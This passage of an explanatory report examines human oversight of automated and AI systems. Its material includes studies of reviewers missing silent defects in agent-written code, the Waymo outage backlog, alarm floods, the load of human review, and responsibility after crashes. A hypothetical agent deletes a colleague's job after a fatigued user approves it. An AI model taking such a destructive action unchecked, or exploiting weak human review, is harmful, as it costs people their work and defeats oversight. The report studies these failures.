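Skill made a clearer difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. The longer time includes the repair, so the difference in checking time was smaller.

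A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a failed test, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the result is suggestive at best.

Two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, far more than a programmer would expect from a good agent. Given the prevalence effect, people would probably catch a smaller share of equally subtle defects in ordinary work, but they would also know their own code better. The defects also varied greatly in difficulty. Programmers fixed 8% of the silent defects in one task and 75% in another.

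### Overseers and discriminatory advice

Some problems don't show in any single case, however carefully the person looks. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied this for the European Commission with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some participants had a system designed to be fair, and others had a generic system that discriminated.

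The overseers were equally likely to follow the advice whether it came from the fair system or the discriminatory one. In signal detection terms, their decisions showed no sensitivity to discrimination in the advice. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it. The system's design therefore affected the outcome, and the overseers did not correct for the discriminatory advice.

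In an earlier account, EU Policy Lab (2024) reports that the overseers largely ignored the advice. Participants followed it in 55% of cases and were more inclined to accept it when it matched their own preferences, such as for candidates similar to themselves. An overseer who shares the system's prejudice won't correct it, and one with a different prejudice may introduce another.

The overseers also lacked the information that would have revealed the problem. If a system rejects a qualified woman, the rejection may look like any other close decision. The pattern shows only across many decisions, for instance if equally qualified men succeed 60% of the time and women 45%. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone monitors results over days or weeks and can have the system changed.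 Pausing each hiring decision for approval provides only real-time oversight.

### When AI decides how many people look

The best evidence that people and machines can divide the work well comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard method or to one in which an AI system first scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, who made the final decisions.

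According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They measured interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next scheduled screening or within two years of the last one.

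| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was mainly meant to show that the new method was not appreciably worse than the standard one. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The method therefore passed, but the trial doesn't show that it reduces interval cancers.

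The method did detect a larger share of cancers, while the share of healthy women recalled for further tests stayed at 1.5%. So the gain came from better telling cancers from healthy tissue, not from radiologists recalling women more readily.

The benefit of the extra detections to the women is less certain. The published rates imply that screening detected about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76. But the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93). So most of the additional cancers probably would not have been diagnosed within two years if screening had missed them. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure deaths.

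The trial also can't separate the effect of sorting the scans from the effect of marking suspicious areas. In ScreenTrustCAD, another breast-screening study, two radiologists instead read each scan without knowing the AI system's result. A scan that the system scored above a threshold went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this design worked better than conventional reading. It doesn't save reading work as MASAI did, because two people still read every scan.

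### Learning when the clinician does better

MASAI used a fixed rule to decide which scans got a second reader. CoDoC, a system introduced in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), instead learns when a diagnostic AI system should defer to a person, without retraining the AI.

CoDoC learns from past cases, using the AI system's confidence score, the clinicians' decision and the correct diagnosis for each. For each score, it estimates how often the AI system and the clinicians were right. It then assigns new cases to whichever was more accurate at that score. Suppose that among scans with scores around 0.4, the AI system was right 70% of the time and the clinicians 85%. CoDoC would send new scans with those scores to the clinicians. If the AI system was right 99.8% of the time at scores near 0 and the clinicians 99.5%, the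 AI system would decide those cases alone. CoDoC also smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores because there are too few cancers to estimate accuracy at each score separately.

The researchers tested CoDoC on stored records from 25,856 women in England, counting any cancer that a biopsy confirmed within 39 months. CoDoC could be set either to detect more cancers or to recall fewer healthy women.

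| Method | Cancers detected | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AI system alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to detect more | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to recall fewer | 68.3% | 96.9% |

CoDoC did better than the AI system alone in both settings and reduced human readings by about two-thirds. Its improvement over the two readers was small but statistically significant for the measure each setting was meant to improve.

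However, Google DeepMind (2023), which developed CoDoC with Google Research, describes the medical settings as hypothetical. The radiologists had made their decisions years earlier, while reading every scan. If they read only the deferred scans, a different share of the scans would show cancer, and that might change how readily the radiologists judge a scan to be cancerous. The stored records can't show whether this would happen.

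In tests on chest X-rays for tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial AI systems. With the other two, the researchers showed that no deferral rule based on the confidence score could have significantly improved the results. If a machine's score doesn't identify the cases where people do better, a designer needs a different signal or a different division of work.

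### When a combination beats both of its parts

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments to find out whether such successes are typical. The experiments had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together, and the paper expressed the differences in standard deviations.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI system, but fell short of the AI system by 0.54 when the AI system was better.

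Two tasks from one study illustrate the difference. An AI system was right 73% of the time at both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In more than 95% of the combinations, the AI system gave input and the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI system. People who are little better than chance at spotting fake reviews have no good basis for overruling a system that is right more often. Anthropic's testers were in a similar position, since the automated check caught over six times as many dangerous commands as they did.

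The experiments in the 2024 analysis mostly used older kinds of AI, but *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) found the same pattern with generative AI. It used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. Only 54 of the 451 experiments also measured the AI system alone, so most of them can't show whether the person improved the result. The researchers checked samples of the agents' work themselves, but describe these checks as small.

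In both analyses, the person and the machine mostly judge the same case. Only 3 of the 106 earlier experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance. Those three showed a gain of 0.22 over the better of the person or the machine alone, but with so little data the gain could be due to chance. The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI divided the labour. The experiments may have differed in other ways, so these results are a reason to test such divisions, not proof that they work.

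### What separates the successes from the failures

Expertise matters most when a problem is hard to notice. MASAI relied on specialists in reading breast images, and advanced programmers found more silent defects than beginners. But experts are still subject to the prevalence effect, so a qualified reviewer can perform poorly in a badly designed job.

A second judgement also has to be independent to add much. Two people checking the same unclear image of a school bus, for example, may make the same mistake. Hiding the machine's answer until the person has decided, as ScreenTrustCAD did, prevents the person from copying it. But the person and the machine can still miss the same difficult cases, as people and the automated check often did in Anthropic's experiment.

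Sorting cases first can make real problems more frequent among the cases that get the most attention. MASAI's 44% saving implies that two radiologists read about 12% of the scans. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that, in Norwegian data, the version of the AI system used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that screening detected. If the share was similar in Sweden, about 1 in 22 of the scans read twice and 1 in 1,000 of those read once contained a detected cancer, compared with 1 in 157 overall. This should weaken the prevalence effect among scans read twice, but could strengthen it among those read by only one radiologist.

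People need enough time to look for evidence, but extra time helps only if they use it well. In Benk and Miller's study, participants who explored evidence took two-thirds longer than those given a recommendation, but were no more accurate overall. The programmers who found silent defects had worked out what could be wrong and tested for it. A compulsory ten-second delay before people can press the approve button would give them more time but wouldn't help them work out what to test.

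The most useful person is often one who has information the machine lacks. On the cluster, a user who is asked "Which job did you mean?" can supply such information, but one who is asked "Allow this command?" mostly has to repeat a judgement that, in Anthropic's experiment, the automated check made far better than people did.

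## How many paused cases can people handle?

Even an operator who judges every case well can settle only a limited number in an hour. This may not matter on an ordinary day, because systems pause at different times, but it does when one event makes many of them pause at once, as a power cut did to Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

### The San Francisco power cut

A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, Fortune reported, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had about 1,000 cars there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars already had a rule to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation before crossing.

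Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its account of the outage, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests. A backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Videos showed cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of the road. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, heard that Waymos were blocking emergency vehicles and called the company's chief executive to ask for the cars' immediate removal. Waymo suspended the service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

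The day's total doesn't explain the backlog. If each of the 7,000 crossings had led to a question that took a minute to answer, a team of 70, about the number Waymo now has on duty, could have answered them in 100 minutes. So the requests probably bunched together, took much longer than a minute each, or reached only a few qualified staff. Waymo doesn't give the number of requests or the waiting times. Before Waymo published its account, experts interviewed by Axios suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo's account doesn't mention this, but a poor connection could have made a backlog worse.

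Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and says they worked well in smaller outages. It responded with a software update that gives every car information about regional power cuts, so that the cars can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also said it would improve its emergency plans and coordination with the city.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure", because the company couldn't help so many cars at once, and said it should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that power cuts are too common in California to count as a rare case.

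In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, an article for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Bryant Walker Smith suggested that poor sorting and assignment of requests could have made the delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage would cause. Smith also noticed that some stopped cars were blocking others. A system that treats each car as a separate case may answer the car at the back first, even though it can't move until the one in front does.

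California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. The California Assembly Transportation Committee (2026) calls them the most significant update since 2018. They are partly a response to the power cut, but they also implement an earlier state law. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a company that runs driverless cars must describe its remote assistance in its safety case, a structured argument that the cars don't pose an unreasonable risk. The description has to cover what triggers a request for help, how quickly staff respond, what they can see, how they are trained, and the average and maximum delay on the connection.

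Companies must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and local officials can order cars out of an emergency zone, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* adds that companies face wider duties to report immobilised vehicles, and that the state can limit the size of a fleet when public safety requires it. The power to limit fleet size could be the most relevant to a backlog. A regulator would learn more about how a company would handle the next power cut by testing how long the last car waits if a third of the fleet needs help within ten minutes than by looking at response times from ordinary days.

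### When a queue stops clearing

If ten operators take an average of one minute per case, together they can settle 600 cases an hour. How long a case waits depends on how close the number arriving each hour comes to that limit.

| Cases per hour | Share of capacity | Average wait for an operator |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50% | Less than a second |
| 540 | 90% | 40 seconds |
| 580 | 97% | 2.6 minutes |
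| 900 | 150% | Keeps growing |

The first three waits come from the standard formula for a queue in which cases arrive independently and some take longer than others. At 300 an hour, about 4% of cases have to wait.

If 900 cases arrive each hour and the team can decide 600, the backlog grows by 300 an hour. After two hours, 600 cases are waiting, so a new case waits an hour. If the load then drops back to 300 an hour, the operators need two more hours to catch up.

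A daily average would hide the backlog. If 900 cases an hour arrive for two hours and 300 an hour for the other 22, the average load is 350 an hour, or 58% of capacity. But 2,400 cases, 29% of the day's total, arrive during the four hours when there is a backlog, and they wait half an hour on average.

Cars waiting on a road can also create new cases. Suppose each waiting car disrupts traffic enough to cause one more request every two hours. After two hours of the surge, about 1,030 cases would be waiting instead of 600. Even if ordinary requests then fell back to 300 an hour, the backlog would keep growing, because the waiting cars would cause another 515 an hour and the team can settle only 600 an hour.

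In this example, the team can recover by itself only if the surge ends within about 83 minutes. At that point, 600 waiting cars are causing 300 requests an hour, which takes up all of the team's spare capacity. After that, the company has to add staff, answer several cars at once or take cars off the road. The rate of half a request per hour for each waiting car is invented, but if waiting cars add requests at any rate, that supports Koopman's view that Waymo should have suspended the service early.

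### Why pauses arrive together

The number of requests is fairly steady if cars need help for unrelated reasons. Suppose 1,000 cars each independently request help once every 200 minutes on average, or 300 requests an hour in total. Most minutes would then have between 3 and 7 requests, and a minute with more than 15 would occur only about once in ten days.

A shared cause changes this without changing the average. If n is the number of cars, p the chance that a given car asks in a given minute, and r the correlation between any two cars, then

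**variance of requests per minute = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × r]**

With 1,000 cars and no correlation, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 2.2 requests. With a correlation of only 0.01, it is 7.4. The operators' workload then varies more than three times as much, even though nobody would notice so weak a correlation by comparing two cars.

The correlation matters more as a fleet grows, because it is multiplied by the number of cars. Problems average out in a large fleet only if they are independent. This may be why Waymo's confirmation requests were manageable in its early years. AI agents' pauses can also share a cause. If an update to the cluster's software removed owners' names from the job list, every agent that had to cancel a job that morning might stop to ask who owned it.

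### Alarm floods in refineries

Refineries and chemical plants have dealt with this problem for decades, because one fault can set off hundreds of alarms. The International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional body for engineers, first published ISA-18.2, a standard for managing alarms, in 2009. The standard's definition of an alarm, repeated in ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022), covers only a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". A signal the operator can't act on belongs in a log or a message to the maintenance team.

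By this test, many confirmation requests shouldn't exist. When a Waymo car already treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and detects that the junction is clear, the operator's "yes" doesn't change the decision.

Bill Hollifield, who sat on the ISA committee for the standard and worked for a company that sells alarm management, gives the target rates in *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates*. One operator can usually handle an alarm every ten minutes, or about 150 a day, without neglecting other duties. The most an operator can manage is two every ten minutes, or about 300 a day. A flood begins at around ten in ten minutes, when operators are likely to miss important alarms. The first two rates are far below the one case a minute in the queue example, because a plant operator has to find the cause, act and then watch whether the action worked. A high level in a tank with three inlets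 and three outlets, for example, has more than a dozen possible causes.

The standard example is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) counted 275 alarms for two operators in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. That is about 25 a minute, 25 times the rate at which an alarm flood begins. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the excessive number of alarms among the causes, along with displays that gave no overview of the process. An overview might have helped the operators recognise the fault without reading the alarms one by one.

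Alarm floods still happen, and one had lasted nearly 12 hours at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, before a fire killed two workers there in September 2022. In that time 3,712 alarms went off, according to CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire*. That is about 309 an hour, which is more than one operator can manage in a day. Several operators shared the alarms, but even ten would have had too many to handle.

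A plant can have alarm floods and still meet most of its targets. Hollifield describes a week with an average of 138 alarms a day, well within the acceptable rate. But 118 of the week's alarms came in a 40-minute flood and 134 in a 30-minute one. If an operator can handle at most ten alarms in ten minutes, about 182 went unanswered. The two floods took up 0.7% of the week. The typical targets in Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* allow floods up to 1% of the time, so the plant would meet that target too. It would fail only the limit on the number of alarms in any single ten-minute period.

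The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) drew the same conclusion from the Toledo fire and told the refinery not to rely on a single measure averaged over a month. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* also records a request that the ISA add targets for individual floods to its standard, covering their number, duration, alarm count and peak rate. The refinery now measures floods daily, and staff review every console that exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes. Companies that run AI agents could use almost the same measures, counting paused cases instead of alarms.

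### The trading halts of 24 August 2015

In the US stock market, a shared cause made pauses hard to end as well as to handle. Under a rule called limit up-limit down, trading in a share stops for at least five minutes when its price moves too far from its recent average. On the morning of 24 August 2015, during a global sell-off, the rule triggered 1,278 halts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, found that they affected 471 securities, an average of nearly three halts each. More than 80% of the halts involved exchange-traded products, according to an SEC official in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*. Most of these products are funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves.

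Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that trading in a fund was more likely to halt the more closely the fund normally followed the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The rule tested each fund separately, but the same fall in the market affected them all.

When one share halts, traders can use the pause to work out a fair price because everything else is still trading. But that morning, nearly half of the shares held by the funds hadn't started trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Traders couldn't easily tell what a fund was worth, so many were unwilling to buy. A fund could resume at a poor price, move too far and halt again. Each halt protected investors in one fund but made other funds harder to price.

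The exchanges later changed how halts start and end, with the SEC's approval. Since 2016, if a share opens without a trade, the rule measures its movement from the previous day's closing price. This prevents some needless halts, because early quotes can be far from any sensible price. Under changes approved in 2017, trading stays paused on every exchange until the one that lists the share has reopened it. If buyers and sellers can't agree on a price within a set limit, that exchange extends the pause by five minutes and widens the limit. Investors may have to wait longer to trade, but another halt is less likely to follow immediately.

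### Reducing the load

The quickest improvement is often to remove triggers that achieve nothing. Hollifield reports that 10 to 30 alarms commonly produce 60% to 80% of a plant's total. Many of them do so because a reading hovers around its limit and switches the alarm on and off. When engineers review every configured alarm and delete those they can't justify, they usually remove 50% to 75% of them. The review takes a team's time, and the team may delete an alarm that somebody later needs. It also can't prevent every flood of alarms, because useful ones can go off together.

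A system can group cases that share a cause so that a person reviews them once. In *From managing to optimizing alarms*, Richard Slaugenhaupt gives the example of a compressor that supplies air to many valves. If its motor fails, a dozen or more devices report low pressure. The operator needs only the first alarm, so the system should suppress the rest. In San Francisco, an operator could have confirmed a district's power outage once instead of once per car.

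The drawback is that one mistake then affects the whole group. Suppose operators are wrong 1% of the time. If they answer 600 cars separately, about six get a wrong answer. If they give all 600 one answer, there is a 99% chance of no mistakes and a 1% chance of 600. The expected number of mistakes is the same, but 600 cars making the same mistake can block a city. The system can also put a case in the wrong group. Police were directing traffic by hand at some junctions that night, and a car there should have followed the officer rather than the rule for four-way stops. Slaugenhaupt warns that grouping rules can be harder to design than a safety system, since they may involve hundreds of alarms and need sensors that reliably identify the cause.

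**Ranking by stakes.** When operators can't settle every case soon, a good rule is to divide the harm per minute of waiting by the minutes needed to settle the case, and start with the highest result. A car blocking an ambulance might do 50 units of harm a minute and take five minutes to free, which gives 10. An empty car at the kerb might do 1 unit a minute and take half a minute, which gives 2. The operator should free the car blocking the ambulance first, even though the empty car is quicker to free. The harm should include the delay to any cars stuck behind, which addresses Smith's point about cars that block each other.

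When the stakes are similar, operators can start with the cases most likely to contain errors. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) uses this approach for two collections of sentences translated into formal logic, where an AI judge has checked each translation. People first review the cases where the judge's output was unreadable, then those where its verdict was uncertain, then those it rejected. They review the ones it accepted only if they have time. The first groups give the largest gain in accuracy per case reviewed.

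Ranking doesn't add capacity, though. At 900 cases an hour, a third still get no answer until the surge ends. Ranking helps only if the lowest-ranked cases have a safe fallback and the system can identify urgent cases without a person's help.

**Limiting questions.** A fixed cap on questions is easy to set, but an agent may use it up on trivial matters and then have to guess about an important one. It works better to set a threshold for how important a question must be, and raise it as the queue grows. In the queue example, one extra question at the peak of the backlog makes the queue one case longer for the two hours it takes to clear, adding two hours to total waiting time. The same question in a quiet hour adds almost no delay.

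The earlier rule for when to ask can take this into account, because the weight it gives a question includes delay. With a mistake weighted at 100 and a question at 2, the rule had the system ask below 93% confidence. If the queue raises the weight of a question to 20, the system should ask only below 75%. More of its mistakes will then get through, which is acceptable only where the fallback and the action are both fairly safe. The system should still need permission for irreversible actions, even when the operators are busy.

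**Surge staff.** The example needs 16 operators to handle 900 cases an hour with an average wait of under a minute. On average, 11 of them would be idle during the 22 quiet hours. A company can give them other work and call them in when needed, but they must arrive before the backlog builds up, and they will have had less practice. It can also share staff between cities, which works for a local power cut but not for a faulty software update that reaches every city on the same day.

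**Fleet-wide rules.** Waymo's update removes questions by giving every car the same information. This is the only remedy here that works equally well for ten cars and ten thousand. However, a faulty rule reaches every car, and staff have fewer chances to notice it because they receive fewer questions. A rule for power cuts should apply only in the affected area and end when the power returns. Staff should also keep checking a sample of crossings.

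Taking on less work has the most predictable effect. A taxi company can stop accepting trips, and a company that uses AI agents can stop giving them new tasks. Managers tend to delay this because it loses income and lets customers down. If they decide in advance when to do it, for instance when the oldest case has waited ten minutes, they won't have to argue about it during the emergency.

### How much review a system needs

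The operators' workload also depends on the choice of AI system, and a system's accuracy is a poor predictor of that workload. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system stated its confidence in its answer, and a person would review the answer if that confidence was below a threshold.

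The reliability of the whole arrangement is

**share accepted × accuracy on those + share reviewed × reviewers' accuracy**

Chatrath and colleagues chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system passed if they could be 95% confident that the combined result was right at least 76% of the time.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
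| Share of cases a person must review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy at which it still passes | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The two systems are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more cases reviewed to reach the target, or 96 more per 1,000 audits. If each case takes ten minutes, that adds 16 hours of work, a day for two people. Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The formula implies that about 84% of its unreviewed answers were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

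A system with more informative confidence can still need more human review. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was more informative, yet Qwen needed people to review 61.9% of cases and MiniMax 33.9%. A system that reports only a few confidence levels allows only a few thresholds, and the nearest one that worked for Qwen sent far more cases to people than the target required. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five levels and met the target only when people reviewed every case. Teams comparing systems should therefore look at several targets, as Chatrath and colleagues advise.

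No one reviewed the cases in this study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, regardless of how many cases they had or how hard the cases were. With GPT-5.4, the arrangement would no longer pass if overwork or approval fatigue reduced their accuracy below 80.5%. With Sonnet 5, their accuracy could fall further before the arrangement failed. Under the 90% assumption, no threshold could raise the combined reliability above 90%. At a target of 85%, all 16 systems had to send more than 90% of their cases to a person.

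## Who is responsible for what happens after a pause?

Suppose a user of the cluster has answered 200 approval requests since the morning and, on the next one, lets the agent delete train-v2. The job belonged to a colleague, who loses three days of results. The log entry reads "approved by user", but this doesn't settle who is responsible, because that question can mean four different things and the user is not the answer to all of them.

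| Question | Answer on the cluster |
|---|---|
| Who caused the loss? | The agent picked the wrong job, the user approved it, and whoever set up the job list left out the owners |
| Who had a duty to prevent it? | The user had to check the request, and the company had to make checking possible |
| Who is legally liable? | Usually the company, because employers generally answer for mistakes that staff make in their work |
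| Who deserves blame? | That depends on what the user could have known and done at the time |

A person can be liable for harm, or help cause it, without deserving blame. The law can make someone pay for harm that was nobody's fault. A user who approved the deletion because the screen showed the wrong owner helped cause the loss but had no reason to refuse.

### The responsibility gap

People usually deserve blame only for what they could control. Andreas Matthias writes in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that control requires a person to know the facts, be free to decide, and have suitable alternatives to choose from. The manufacturer of an ordinary product gives the user this control through instructions that explain what to expect. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

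Matthias argues that this arrangement fails when machines learn while they work. In one example, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing them to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. Nobody had enough control over the lift's behaviour to deserve blame for it. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap.

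The gap is narrower than it first appears. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer may be at fault for selling such lifts without warning of the dangers. A company can also foresee a kind of mistake without foreseeing each instance. If its agent picks the wrong job once in 500 deletions, nobody can tell which deletion will go wrong, but the company knows some will, and it can decide whether to use the agent and what safeguards to add. Matthias later told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

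A pause puts a person in charge of each doubtful case, but this doesn't close the gap if the person can't properly supervise the machine. Matthias rejects human supervision as a solution for a program that diagnoses lung cancer, because the program is meant for places that have no specialist to check its work. Supervision also fails when the machine has information that the person lacks, or works too fast for anyone to follow. A user who approves a command without being able to tell what it will do has little more control over the result than the lift's manufacturer had.

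### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that good design can prevent such gaps. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, in which many governments agreed that people should stay in control without a detailed account of what that meant. Having a person in the loop doesn't guarantee such control, since that person might only press a button when a light comes on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

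Tracking means the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. One test is to change a fact and see whether the behaviour changes as it should. An image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. An approval step can fail in the same way. If the user would have seen the same screen and clicked the same button no matter who owned the job train-v2, the decision didn't track ownership, even when the job was the user's own.

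Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. On the cluster, the agent's developers may know that it confuses similar names but assume that users will check. The user may accept responsibility for each approval but believe that the agent has already checked the owner. Everyone has then acted reasonably given what they believed, but no one meets both requirements.

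A person can also be responsible because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be too impaired to avoid a crash, but is still responsible for deciding to drink and drive. Pilots should likewise check before a flight that the cockpit systems will let them do their duty, and designers should make that check possible. An operator who could do nothing at the moment of decision may still be responsible for switching on a mode they didn't understand. A manager who gave that operator 200 cases an hour may be responsible too.

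Meeting both conditions doesn't make an outcome good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. The commander is guilty because the weapon is under meaningful human control.

### The moral crumple zone

While Matthias is concerned with harm for which nobody is to blame, *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is about people who get too much of the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Elish argues that the operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology.

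Her examples include two accidents described earlier. Less than two weeks after the meltdown at Three Mile Island, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming it mainly on human error. The operators had shut off the pumps, but the control room had no direct reading of a crucial water level. For Air France 447, Elish points to how regulators certify autopilots, which count as working correctly if they give the pilot the specified time to take over. The autopilot on flight 447 disconnected as designed, so by that standard only the pilots could have failed.

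Blame sometimes falls on the manufacturer rather than the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its display led technicians to believe it had not delivered a dose, so they repeated the treatment. Investigators traced the problem to the software, and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish notes that by the time the public heard about the problem, months of inquiry had established the fault. After a highly publicised crash, by contrast, people form an opinion within days, when the operator's mistake may be the only one they know about.

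Elish studies how the press and the public assign blame, mostly in the United States, rather than legal liability. Her cases show that crumple zones occur but can't show how common they are.

### The fatal crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

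According to the NTSB, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the situation exceeded what its braking was specified to handle. It was also designed not to use emergency braking to reduce the severity of a collision, and relied on the operator to intervene instead. Vasquez, the operator, was looking down towards her phone until about one second before the car hit Herzberg.

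The car approached at 45 mph, a speed at which it would travel about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard can stop in about 60 metres. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. In one second, the car would travel about 20 metres, which is too short a distance to stop in even with an instant reaction.

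The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had made such a lapse more likely and more dangerous. The company had removed the second operator from its test cars and deactivated Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. It could check whether its operators were paying attention but rarely did. The NTSB called prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the loss of vigilance that comes from supervising a system that usually works. Robert Sumwalt, then its chairman, called the actions of the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", as quoted in Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture*.

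Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty* adds that the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Uber reportedly settled a lawsuit with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company with a crime.

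| Question | Vasquez | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Wasn't watching the road | Its software misjudged the pedestrian and left emergency braking to the operator |
| Duty | To watch the road and take over | To assess the risks and keep operators attentive |
| Legal outcome | Criminal conviction and probation | Reported settlement, no criminal charge |
| Grounds for blame | Looked at her phone for long periods | Relied on one person's attention after removing other protections |

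The pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed, according to the NTSB.

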